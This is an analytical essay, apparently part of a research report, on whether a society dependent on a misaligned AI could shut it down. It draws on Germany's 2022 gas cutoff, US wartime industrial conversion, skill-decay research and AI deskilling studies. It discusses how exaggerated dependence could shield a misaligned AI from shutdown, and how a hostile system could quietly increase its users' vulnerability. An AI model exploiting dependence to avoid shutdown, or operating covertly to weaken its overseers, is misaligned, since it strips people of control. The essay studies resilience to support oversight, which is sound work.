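If a country had to shut down a misaligned AI that most of its institutions used, the fall might be much larger than 20 per cent. The table below applies the same formula to larger cuts. The 2.7 per cent figure comes from Moll and colleagues, and the rest are new calculations.

| Share of the input lost | Output lost at *σ* = 0.05, *α* = 1% | Output lost at *σ* = 0.5, *α* = 1% | Output lost at *σ* = 0.05, *α* = 10% | Output lost at *σ* = 0.5, *α* = 10% |
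|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 36% | 1% | 44% | 9% |
| 90% | 87% | 8% | 89% | 47% |

When *σ* is 0.05 and *α* is 1 per cent, the loss stays small until the cut reaches about 21 per cent. After that, the easy savings have been used up, and output falls almost in step with the input. Germany's 20 per cent reduction is just short of that point. Without extra imports, Germany would have had 41 per cent less gas, and the formula gives a loss of about 25 per cent for a cut of that size. The 0.05 is an assumption, and Germany's true elasticity may well have been higher, but the calculation suggests that the replacement imports mattered at least as much as the savings.

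Raising *α* to 10 per cent represents an input with a larger role in the economy. If substitution is very hard, this barely changes the loss of output from a 90 per cent cut, since output nearly disappears either way. But the loss rises from 8 to 47 per cent if substitution is moderately easy.

The formula also implies that if *σ* is below 1, losing an input entirely reduces output to zero, however small the input's share. If *σ* is above 1, the economy can do without the input, and with *σ* at 2 and *α* at 1 per cent, losing it would reduce output by only 2 per cent. Whether a society could withdraw AI completely would therefore depend on whether *σ* for AI was above or below 1.

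### Why substitution gets easier with time

A glassworks can't switch its furnace from gas to oil overnight, but it may be able to with enough notice, and at least one German furnace did switch. Given several years, the company could build a different kind of furnace. Each new option can only help, since the company can ignore it. Elasticities therefore tend to rise with time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle.

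Gas savings in German industry followed this pattern. Researchers at the Hertie School estimated that savings, adjusted for temperature, rose from 4 per cent in September 2021 to 19 per cent a year later. Gas prices also rose steeply over that year, so the extra time was not the only reason savings grew.

In the production function, a small increase in how well people can substitute can prevent much of the damage from a shortage. Suppose an economy loses half its supply of an input that makes up 1 per cent of spending. At *σ* = 0.05, it loses 36 per cent of its output. The loss falls to 18 per cent at 0.1 and to only about 3 per cent at 0.2. The economy would have a terrible quarter if *σ* took three months to rise from 0.05 to 0.2, and a long depression if it took three years. An estimate of how well people can substitute is therefore not much use without an estimate of how quickly they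 can do it.

### Why economies substitute better than single plants

Many industrial leaders said their plants could not run without gas, and some were right about their own equipment. But production can move between plants, even if no plant can use less gas per tonne.

Suppose one glassworks needs 1 unit of gas per tonne of glass and another needs 2. If each makes 100 tonnes, they use 300 units in total. If the supply falls by a fifth, to 240 units, and both cut production equally, they make 160 tonnes. But if the efficient glassworks has room to make 120 tonnes, the other can use the remaining 120 units to make 60, for a total of 180 tonnes. Output then falls by 10 per cent instead of 20, even though neither glassworks needs less gas per tonne than before. In 1955, the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that an economy made up of firms that can't substitute at all can still behave as if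 its elasticity of substitution were 1.

Trade also helps an economy find substitutes. According to research that Moll and colleagues cite, just 300 products account for about 90 per cent of German industry's gas use, and countries trade these products heavily. A company can therefore save gas by importing a product that takes a lot of gas to make, instead of making it, without changing the rest of its work.

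High prices encouraged these changes, and the government took care not to remove the incentive. In one of Moll and colleagues' examples, a household uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours of gas a year, and the price rises from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, which raises its annual bill from €500 to €2,500. Capping the price at 12 cents would reduce the bill to €1,200, but the household would then save only 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour it cut. The German scheme instead paid a fixed sum based on past consumption, €1,040 in this case, so the household still saved the full 25 cents.

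Clean Energy Wire's *Solidarity topped high prices as main driver of heating savings during 2022* reports on a study of more than 100,000 apartment buildings by DIW, a German research institute. The study found that political motives, such as solidarity during the war in Ukraine, explained more of the heating savings than high prices did. People knew who had caused the shortage and why they were turning down the heating. People might make fewer sacrifices during an AI shutdown if they doubted that the AI was dangerous.

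### What the crisis cost

Output that stays flat can still be well below what it would have been with the growth people expected. *The Energy Crisis in Germany and the Design of a Resilient Energy* (Krebs, 2023) compares German output with the forecasts that leading German institutes had made before the crisis. Over the year from spring 2022, output was 4.3 per cent lower than forecast. By the same method, the loss was 2.5 per cent in the Covid-19 crisis of 2020 and 5.8 per cent in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009.

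If gas had caused the whole 4.3 per cent, the estimate of 1 to 3 per cent would have been too low. But Krebs's method also counts other effects of the war, such as uncertainty and higher interest rates, and it assumes that Germany would otherwise have recovered strongly from the pandemic. Krebs had written one of the more pessimistic forecasts. He says its range of 5 to 12 per cent was for a worst case in which Germany ran short of gas, which didn't happen.

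Workers lost more than the output figures suggest. Real wages fell by 4 per cent in 2022, the largest fall since records began in 1950. The country's bill for imported energy rose from €70 billion to €137 billion. These losses were serious, but the government, the hospitals and the power grid kept working. For the question of takeover, whether a society can still act matters more than whether it stays as rich.

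Krebs also doubts there was much substitution. He cites an analysis by the institutes which found that two-thirds of industry's gas savings in 2022 came from lower production, and only one-third from other fuels or greater efficiency. This finding and Moll and colleagues' conclusion could both be right. When BASF makes less ammonia in Germany and imports it instead, the change counts as lost production in a study of German factories but as substitution in a study of the whole economy.

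Some of the damage has lasted. According to Clean Energy Wire, production in energy-intensive industries fell by 15 per cent between February 2022 and March 2026, and production of glass, ceramics and similar materials by 25 per cent. The Banque de France points out that the chemical industry uses gas as a raw material as well as a fuel, which makes gas complicated and often expensive to replace.

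In a comment published with the paper by Moll and colleagues, the economist James Hamilton objects that the simple production function keeps all workers and machines employed, which rules out a recession by assumption. He still thinks the original forecast was largely correct, mainly because Germany didn't have to adjust alone. Its pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, but it also exported less, so its net imports fell by only about 2 billion. Gas use across the European Union fell by 18 per cent, which left more for the countries that needed it most, and the EU supported this with emergency rules on saving and storing gas. Germany's experience is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if every supplier failed together.

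### Whether Germany needed the extra months

Germany had six months between the invasion and the end of Nord Stream deliveries, and it used some of that time to fill its gas stores. Critics argued that an immediate stop would have left too little gas for the winter, but Moll and colleagues calculate that there would have been enough. Germany imported about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas from April to August 2022, and it had about 160 left in storage at the end of the winter. Without those imports, it would still have had about 60, or about a quarter of its storage capacity.

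This assumes that people would have used just as much gas, although they would probably have saved more if supplies had been lower. A stop in April would also have given Germans until autumn before demand rose, since they use about three times as much gas in winter as in summer. Germany did have a mild October, but Moll and colleagues calculate that warmth beyond the long-term warming trend accounted for less than 13 per cent of the savings in 2022. They also count it as bad luck that French nuclear plants produced unusually little electricity, a drought reduced hydropower, and a fire closed a large American gas export plant.

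Krebs thinks an embargo in March would have been much more expensive, with gas prices rising above €300 per megawatt-hour in the spring and staying there until winter. In the models he cites, a severe shortage reduces output by 8 to 10 per cent. Moll and colleagues accept that an earlier stop would probably have cost more. Their calculation shows that Germany would not have run out of gas if it had got the same supplies from elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much Germany would have had to pay for them while the rest of Europe was also looking for gas.

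The gas in storage added a long survival time to Germany's margin, and the months before the stop added some usable warning. Even the hypothetical stop in April would have come when demand was about to fall. A sudden stop in January, after a cold autumn had emptied the storage sites, would have been much harder to withstand.

### How believing in dependence can paralyse a government

Germany's leaders probably thought the country was more dependent on Russia than it was. They relied heavily on advice from business leaders, some of whom had made large investments that depended on Russian gas. BASF's chief executive warned of economic destruction in a newspaper interview on 31 March 2022. Within a month, the company told investors it could halve its gas use without stopping production. Moll and colleagues argue that exaggerated fears made the government more cautious about sanctions and about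 helping Ukraine.

Ford's suppliers, by contrast, understated their recovery times. A company's claims about its dependence are therefore likely to reflect what it has to gain, and a company that feared a ban on its AI might claim that the ban would make it collapse.

Exaggeration of this kind could protect a misaligned AI even in a society that could cope without it. If officials think a shutdown would cost 12 per cent of output when it would really cost 2, they will want the probability that the AI is dangerous to be six times as high before they shut it down. A government that had measured its dependence on AI beforehand would be less likely to be frightened by exaggerated estimates.

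### Gas that went missing in 2021

Russia had begun to withhold gas well before the invasion. During 2021, the state company Gazprom gradually cut its pipeline deliveries to Europe by almost 20 per cent. It also controlled several gas storage sites in Europe, including Germany's largest, at Rehden, and kept them nearly empty. The price of gas rose from less than €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of the year to almost €150 in December.

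The price was public, but few people understood its cause. Moll and colleagues say the media largely failed to notice the withholding, probably in part because data on gas flows were hard to get. Commentators offered technical, commercial and legal explanations, so neither the public nor policymakers felt much urgency, and Germany mostly didn't use what were, in hindsight, months of warning.

In the year before the gas stopped, Gazprom's conduct resembled hostile operation more than a loss of service. It kept delivering gas while making its customers more vulnerable, and people could explain each shortfall as an ordinary business problem. This is evidence that people can miss an attack on a market they watch every day, though Germany's recovery after the cutoff is good evidence about substitution.

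### How AI differs from gas

AI may be easier to replace than gas in some ways. Software needs no pipeline or terminal, so an office with accounts at two AI companies could switch between them in minutes. An organisation could also keep a copy of an open-weight model on its own computers, much as Germany kept gas underground. If a single supplier failed, these precautions might make the loss milder than Germany's.

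Substitutes would help less if people shut an AI down because it was misaligned. Norwegian gas burns much like Russian gas, but nobody could assume that a rival's model, or a stored copy of the old one, was free of the same problem. Officials might have to withdraw several models at once. The cut could then be closer to 90 per cent than to 20, and the result of a cut that large depends heavily on *σ*.

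Spending on AI could also be a poor guide to how much people need it. An AI that did a hospital clerk's job for a hundredth of the clerk's wage would take up a tiny share of the hospital's budget, and that share would shrink further as the AI got cheaper. Krebs quotes a 2013 speech in which Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, made a similar point about electricity. There would hardly be an economy without it, but because it makes up only about 4 per cent of the economy, a naive economist might conclude that losing 80 per cent of it would reduce output by only about 3 per cent. The production function gives a much larger loss if substitution is hard enough. With *α* at 4 per cent and *σ* at 0.05, output falls by 76 per cent.

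Germany also kept its other inputs when the gas stopped, including the engineers, traders and factory managers who could organise the response. The production function likewise holds all other inputs constant. Dependence on AI would weaken some of those inputs before any failure, because the clerks who could have replaced the AI would have left. Under the Le Chatelier principle, *σ* rises after a shock as people find new options, but it could still fall in the years before the shock. An economy could also become less able to shift production if competition drove out the firms that used little AI, because nobody with a working alternative would be left to take on more orders.

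Prices would also help less. When gas became expensive, millions of people used less of it without anyone having to explain why, but the price of an AI might not change when it turned hostile. After a shutdown, the price of the remaining trustworthy AI would probably rise, and governments could copy the German scheme by paying users a fixed sum based on their past use. Hospitals might still need priority, because an advertising company could outbid them.

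The gas figures also measure output over months, so they may not show what happens in a single week. A chemical company can make up for a lost week of production later, but a hospital with 10 days of drugs needs a substitute by the eleventh day, even if the economy as a whole would find one by the end of the year.

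## What wartime mobilisation shows about rapid conversion

Germany relied mostly on prices to adjust in 2022, but a government can also order factories to make something else. The United States did this on an enormous scale in the Second World War. It stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and the carmakers turned to making aircraft, tanks and guns. A country that could convert its industry like this might also be able to replace an AI it had to shut down. Whether the comparison holds depends on how long the conversion took and what made it possible.

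### From cars to bombers

Car production stopped within weeks, but making bombers in quantity took years. Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which built the B-24 heavy bomber, was the first big factory of the wartime push in Detroit, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How Detroit Went from Motor City to the Arsenal of Democracy*. A published *Chronology* of the plant shows that Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941 and finished the first B-24 on 10 September 1942, almost 17 months later. It dates peak output, one bomber every 63 minutes, to March 1944, nearly three years after the groundbreaking. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* dates that pace to April, when workers built 453 aircraft.

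More than half of those three years came after the first bomber. Ford had to work out how to make aircraft the way it made cars, for example by replacing some riveted parts with castings and soft metal dies with hard steel ones. It also had to find housing for its workers. In May 1942 the government announced a permanent town of 6,000 homes. In August, two days after state police evicted workers who were camping near the plant in unsanitary conditions, the government cut the plan to 2,500 homes. In October it switched to temporary buildings, and the first dormitories opened in February 1943. That August, the Army Air Forces confronted Ford for repeatedly missing production schedules.

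### Liberty ships and the value of practice

Shipyards improved faster. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,580 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, between 1941 and 1945. The economist Peter Thompson (1997) compiled building times for the four largest yards in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*

| Yard | Days to build first ship | Days to build last ship | Record (days) |
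|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 273 | 48 | 31 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 159 | 27 | 7 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 244 | 40 | 28 |
| Oregon | 253 | 25 | 20 |

The seven-day ship was a publicity stunt, and Richmond's next fastest took 25 days. The table also leaves out the time it took to build the yards. Work on Calship began in January 1941, and the yard delivered its first ship in February 1942, more than 13 months later.

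Economists have often used these ships as evidence of learning by doing, in which people get faster because they have done a job before. A common formula is

*h*ₙ = *h*₁ × *n*^(−*b*)

where *h*ₙ is the labour needed for the *n*th ship and *b* measures how quickly labour falls. Calship needed 1.735 million hours for its first Liberty ship and 475,000 for its last, after building 336. This works out at about 14 per cent less labour each time the yard's total output doubled.

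The formula would fit just as well if something other than practice had raised productivity. Thompson found that Calship's equipment had grown along with its output. Two-thirds of the investment the government authorised there came after the yard's original plans, and it paid for things such as larger cranes and automatic welding equipment. Across the programme, perhaps half of the growth in productivity reflected slow work on the first dozen or so ships, when many yards were still unfinished. Some of the speed also came from sacrificing quality. Bonuses for fast work encouraged bad welding, and more than a tenth of the fleet developed fractures.

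In 1997 Thompson concluded that learning explained almost nothing at Calship once these causes were accounted for, though he softened this conclusion in the version he published in 2001. If equipment mattered most, a society trying to replace its AI could not rely on people getting better with practice. It would need spare equipment or the means to make more. Practice might matter more in office work, such as placing orders by telephone, which doesn't require heavy equipment.

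Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that the yards lost little, or perhaps none, of what they had learned. But the yards were building ships continually, so this is weak evidence about skills that people have stopped using.

### Replacing natural rubber

Rubber is a closer comparison with AI, because the United States lost something it already depended on. In *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, the economic historian Alexander Field (2026) describes how Japan took Singapore in February 1942 and then most of the plantations of Southeast Asia, which had supplied 97 per cent of American rubber. Nobody could make a satisfactory tyre without natural rubber.

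The US stock of rubber peaked at about 634,000 long tons in April 1942. Americans had used 781,000 tons in 1941, and at that rate the stock would have lasted less than ten months, ignoring the small imports that continued. The first plant to make butadiene, the main ingredient of synthetic rubber, did not open until April 1943. The country would have run out before then if the government had not restricted rubber use. Consumption fell to 394,000 tons in 1942, and at that rate the same stock would have lasted 19 months. To save tyres, the government imposed a 35 mph speed limit and rationed petrol nationwide, even though petrol was plentiful.

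The synthetic rubber programme eventually had 51 plants, built for about $700 million. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) puts production of the main type at 3,271 long tons by mid-1942 and 756,000 by 1945. The government had planned on 400,000 tons for 1943 but got less than half of that. Synthetic rubber became plentiful in 1944, about two years after the cutoff, but manufacturers still had to blend it with natural rubber for almost every product, and aircraft tyres needed natural rubber alone. At the end of 1944 the country had only 94,000 tons of natural rubber left, and officials expected it to run out in 1946 if the war continued.

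The government had known about the danger for years. In 1930 Major Dwight Eisenhower proposed subsidising 400,000 acres of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, but nobody acted on his report. Congress paid for a guayule programme in March 1942, three weeks after Singapore fell. The shrub takes four years to mature, so farmers ploughed up most of the crop before it yielded much rubber. Money could not make the shrub mature faster, just as it can't do much to shorten a surgeon's training.

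Oil companies had drawn up a plan for synthetic rubber by November 1940. Jesse Jones, who controlled much of the government's lending, cancelled it three months later because he did not want to waste money on expensive plants. His office claimed that the stock of natural rubber would last three years. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, more than a year after the plan was drawn up, nobody had begun to build a butadiene plant.

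Field calculates that the government could have spent about $780 million to buy and store enough extra natural rubber to replace all the synthetic rubber made during the war. Building and running the synthetic plants cost about $2.16 billion, and the extra stock would have been available immediately. A society that depends on AI has a similar choice between paying for a standby system now and trying to build one after a failure, although a stock of rubber needs less upkeep than a team that can run a water supply by hand.

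### Whether any good is essential

The American economist Mancur Olson thought governments worried too much about losing particular goods. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), he asked how Britain had survived the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars without famine, although it depended heavily on imported food. He argued that no good is essential as such, because every good has trivial uses as well as important ones, and a rich country that loses part of its supply can give up the trivial ones.

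A VoxEU column gives two examples from the Second World War. Before the war, Britain got nearly two-thirds of its calories from abroad. By 1942 food imports had halved since the start of the war, but the average person ate about as many calories as before, and the government never rationed bread or potatoes during the war. Germany coped with a similar loss in industry. In 1943 American bombers largely destroyed factories that made about half its ball bearings, which Allied analysts considered essential to arms production. This had almost no effect on German arms output. Many machines worked just as well with plain bearings, so German firms could save the ball bearings for the machines that needed them and rebuild the factories elsewhere.

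Olson accepted that substitution had limits, and expected it to work mainly in wealthy economies that lost only part of their supply. In the summer of 1944, repeated bombing of Germany's synthetic oil plants cut the country's oil supply below its consumption, just as it was losing access to Romanian oil. By December, the German army was planning an offensive that relied on capturing Allied fuel.

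The American rubber shortage fits Olson's argument at first. The country halved its consumption in a year, largely at the expense of civilian drivers, and kept fighting. But losing 97 per cent of its supply eventually affected essential uses too. Field thinks the shortage probably made it impossible to invade France in 1943, as the Allies had originally planned.

Olson's argument gives some reason for optimism about a partial loss of AI, since a country could reserve the remaining AI for its most important uses. But if the remaining AI had the same dangerous flaw as the AI that was lost, the loss would be more like that of rubber than that of ball bearings.

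### A head start and a safe distance

The United States began to convert before it entered the war. France and Britain ordered aircraft and paid for new factories, and in January 1941 the US government announced a plan to build 200 cargo ships for Britain. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant almost eight months before Pearl Harbor. If it had waited for the attack and built at the same pace, the first bomber would have appeared in May 1943.

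Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, warns against exaggerating this head start. By December 1941, the country had spent barely 5 per cent of what it would spend on defence between 1940 and the end of the war, and had completed only one in twelve of the more than 300,000 aircraft it would build. Mobilisation peaked in November 1943, just under two years after Pearl Harbor. These figures understate the value of the early work, however, because a half-built factory saves months of later work even though it has produced nothing.

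The country also had spare capacity. After the Depression it had idle factories, unemployed workers and huge grain surpluses. Manufacturers could turn grain into alcohol, and alcohol into butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Plants that used alcohol produced about three-quarters of the butadiene made up to June 1944, while the larger petroleum plants were behind schedule. An economy without spare capacity would have had to take these resources from other uses.

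The American mainland was also largely safe from attack. Field mentions two direct attacks: a submarine shelled oil tanks in California to little effect, and a balloon bomb killed six people in Oregon. German submarines disrupted oil shipments along the coast, but no enemy could bomb Willow Run during the three years Ford took to bring it to full production.

### More output, lower productivity

Even with these advantages, conversion was inefficient. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. He calculates its growth as

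output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

By this measure, American manufacturing productivity fell by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945, or about 18 per cent in all. Over the longer period from 1941 to 1948, it fell by 1.4 per cent a year.

This is surprising, since each ship and bomber took less labour as production went on. Field's explanation is that factories kept having to start again. A plant might get better at making B-24s, then lose most of what its workers had learned when it switched to the B-29, a larger bomber that cost about three times as much. Shortages also left workers and machines idle. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) notes that learning raised productivity between 1942 and 1943, but by less than it had fallen the year before.

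The wartime figures are uncertain because only the government bought bombers, so there was no market price to show how much better a B-29 was. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced that productivity fell. Field puts more weight on comparing 1941 with 1948, years when the economy mostly produced for civilians.

If Field is right, the United States produced so much by using far more labour and capital, but less efficiently than before. That is still a success for a country trying to win a war, but it is less encouraging for a society that has just lost its AI, because it might have no more workers and machines than before and would have to switch to unfamiliar methods everywhere at once.

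### Ventilators, drones and shells

More recent conversions have varied just as widely in speed. In March 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, General Motors partnered with Ventec, a small company that already had a working ventilator. They shipped the first machines from a plant in Indiana about a month later and had made 30,000 by the start of September. Ukraine's drone production grew from a few thousand in 2022 to around two million in 2024, by the government's count. Most were small aircraft that workshops could assemble from commercial parts, many of them Chinese.

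Artillery shell production has taken much longer to expand. The United States was making about 14,000 large shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The army aimed for 100,000 a month by late 2025, but output that year was only about 40,000 a month. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, and it delivered roughly half of them by the deadline. Shells need explosives and heavy presses, which come from specialised plants that take years to build and have few other customers. Butadiene was a similar bottleneck in 1942 because it had no other commercial use, so there was no existing supply to divert.

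### What an AI-dependent society would keep

Conversion took months when people already had a tested design, a supply of parts and a suitable building, but years when they had to build specialised plants first. Replacing AI could also be quick or slow. A tax office might move experienced staff between departments within weeks, but a country that needed a new AI it could trust, or a new generation of grid engineers, would probably wait years.

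Both are too slow for a hospital with 10 days of drugs. The United States could take two years to convert because its economy already provided food, heat and medical care, and the things it was waiting for were additions to these. Even when it lost its rubber supply, the government had a stock that it could make last.

The American conversion also relied on intact factories, skilled workers, communications and a working administration. A society that shut down its AI would probably keep its factories, unlike Germany in 1944, though some machines might not run without AI to control them. It would keep its telephone networks if engineers could operate them without AI. Its supply of skilled workers would depend on how many people had kept practising the work that AI had taken over. In the 1940s, women, teenagers and older people filled many of the new jobs, but they had experienced managers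 and engineers to direct them.

Administration may be the hardest of these to keep. In 1942 officials decided which factories got steel, who got petrol and how much rubber each industry could use. This required legal powers, accurate records and enough clerks to enforce the rules. Losing rubber made it harder for the clerks to drive to work, but it didn't stop them from doing their jobs. If a government used AI to keep its records and plan its supplies, shutting the AI down would disrupt the offices responsible for organising a replacement.

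## Whether people could still do the work by hand

A country that had to shut down a dangerous AI would need manual fallback, which means running a function with people and simple tools while its automated system is unavailable. In the first weeks, it would depend mainly on people who already knew how to do the AI's work. The wartime factories had experienced workers to teach newcomers, but a society that had used AI for a long time might have few left.

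### How a fallback disappears

Skills can fade within months once people stop practising. Employers may also stop training newcomers, which does no harm until trained workers begin to leave. An employer can throw out equipment and paperwork, such as order forms, in an afternoon. Losing trained workers to retirement usually takes longest. If a workforce is spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65 and recruitment stops, a quarter of it will have retired after ten years and half after twenty.

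A fallback requires both the equipment and people who know how to use it. The United States has been switching off some of the radio beacons that aircraft used before satellite navigation, but it is keeping a smaller network in case satellite signals fail. Those beacons will help only pilots who remember how to navigate by them.

### What automation leaves people to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the practice people need for the work it leaves them. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to a human operator, who watches the machine and takes over when it fails. The operator no longer handles ordinary cases, but the cases that require a person are likely to be harder.

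Bainbridge took her main examples from industrial plants. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again. If the readings then swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last adjustment was clumsy.

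Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. At manually run plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has had no such preparation, so even a well-trained operator may need time before they can act sensibly.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that nobody could expect later generations to have those skills. An organisation that tests its manual fallback soon after installing an AI might therefore get a reassuring result that would no longer be true fifteen years later. Some people do try to keep their skills. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

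### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles. They measured skill loss as the fall in the average score divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. People had lost almost no skill immediately after training, but they had lost about 1.3 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then perform like someone who had been in the bottom tenth just after training.

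That estimate for more than a year is based on only three results. Half of the results in the main analysis covered gaps of a week or less, and 88 per cent of the data came from laboratories. The losses were also smaller after one to three months than within the first week, probably because the studies tested different skills.

A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covered 1,344 measurements of skills that involve physical movement. Without practice, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Someone who has not done a job for half a year might therefore still work quickly but make more mistakes.

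Arthur and colleagues found that mental skills faded by 1.15 standard deviations and physical skills by 0.75. Findings differ on fixed sequences of steps, such as the checks before a flight. These held up relatively well in that review, but *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* associated them with greater decay. An organisation can write down a fixed sequence, so this disagreement matters less for falling back on manual work than the loss of mental skills, which both reviews found.

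Recovery takes longer when people's skills have faded, even if nobody has left. Suppose a hospital needs to place 400 drug orders a day, and four clerks who do this regularly can place 100 each. After years of letting an AI do it, each clerk manages only 50 on the first day without it and improves by 5 a day. They need ten days to get back to full speed, and by then they are 1,100 orders behind, almost three days' work. Because the same four clerks still work there, the managers would have had no reason to expect the delay.

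### Pilots without their computers

People who supervise a machine may keep more of their skill than people who stop working altogether. In one experiment, 16 airline pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flight hours used a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to handle the aircraft was mostly intact. Even without the autopilot and the display that normally showed them how to steer, they went off course in only 1 of 48 attempts to follow a route to the airport.

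The pilots had far more trouble when they lost the navigation computer and had to use radio beacons. All of them had learned this method in training, but none still practised it. They could generally tune the equipment and fly to a beacon, but some then lost track of where they were or what came next. Only one pilot finished the exercise without a significant error.

The researchers also turned off the system that warns of instrument failures and made the pilot's altimeter give false readings. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but five did not visibly check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practised such failures in their regular training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones.

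Nobody had given these pilots the same test before they began flying automated aircraft, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. But it suggests that an organisation could overestimate how well its staff would work by hand if it tested the wrong skill. For example, a hospital clerk might remember how to fill in an order form but not how to work out which of yesterday's orders never arrived.

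### Doctors who stop using AI

The best-known evidence about AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out growths on the screen and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total.

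The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they had already learned the skill. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The AI may not have caused it, though. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland suspending its screening programme, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

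Two other figures in the Polish data make a simple loss of skill less likely. After the AI was introduced, doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without it, so they had plenty of practice. When they used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, no better than their rate without it a few months earlier. Something about the patients or the workload may have lowered the rate both with and without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the effect might wear off sooner than a loss of skill would.

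A Norwegian trial tested how doctors perform after they lose access to AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2 per cent after they lost it, which is not a significant change. Less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but their results afterwards were not significantly different from before.

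Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. But their trial can't rule out a moderate lasting loss, because the uncertainty in the result for experienced doctors allows for a true fall to roughly 23 per cent. A Japanese study, summarised in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), followed 53 doctors over three years and found no decline in their work without AI. Those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others did not change significantly. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss.

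Together, these studies give little reason to expect experienced doctors to lose their skill within months if they continue to do some of the work unaided. They provide almost no evidence about doctors who have used AI for every examination for ten years, as doctors in a society dependent on AI would have.

### Where the next experts would come from

Experienced workers could lose skills by relying on AI, and people who learn a job with AI may never acquire those skills. In a randomised trial at Anthropic in 2026, 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people would need if they had to check an AI's work or do without it. The AI group finished the task slightly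 sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Some people in the AI group did well, especially those who asked the assistant to explain things instead of just taking its code. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The trial also lasted only one short session, and people might catch up over months of real work.

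AI can also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues compared doctors in Kraków who had trained with AI with others trained conventionally, and found that the AI-trained doctors later performed better on measures of quality. The study included only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the difference. When an AI points out a growth, the doctor also still has to handle the camera and examine the growth. Learners have much less to do when an AI writes a whole program for them.

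None of this helps if employers stop hiring beginners. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers by AI. If the gap lasted, the loss of experienced workers would become visible only later. An employer that hired no junior accountants this year would still have all its senior ones, but in ten years it would have nobody with ten years' experience.

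The gap may also have causes other than AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and higher interest rates made many firms more cautious about recruiting. Some firms have also moved junior work abroad. These pressures could fall hardest on the jobs that AI can do, so the causes are difficult to separate. For the fallback, the cause matters less than whether hiring recovers, because a drop in hiring for any reason leaves fewer people learning to do the work by hand.

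### Two fallbacks that worked

On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment that operators needed to close the breakers remotely, so crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours. The control systems took much longer to repair, so staff operated some equipment by hand for months.

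The Ukrainian crews responded quickly because the breakers still had manual controls and the crews were used to working with them. A utility with newer equipment and fewer field staff might have had a longer blackout, even if its computers were better protected.

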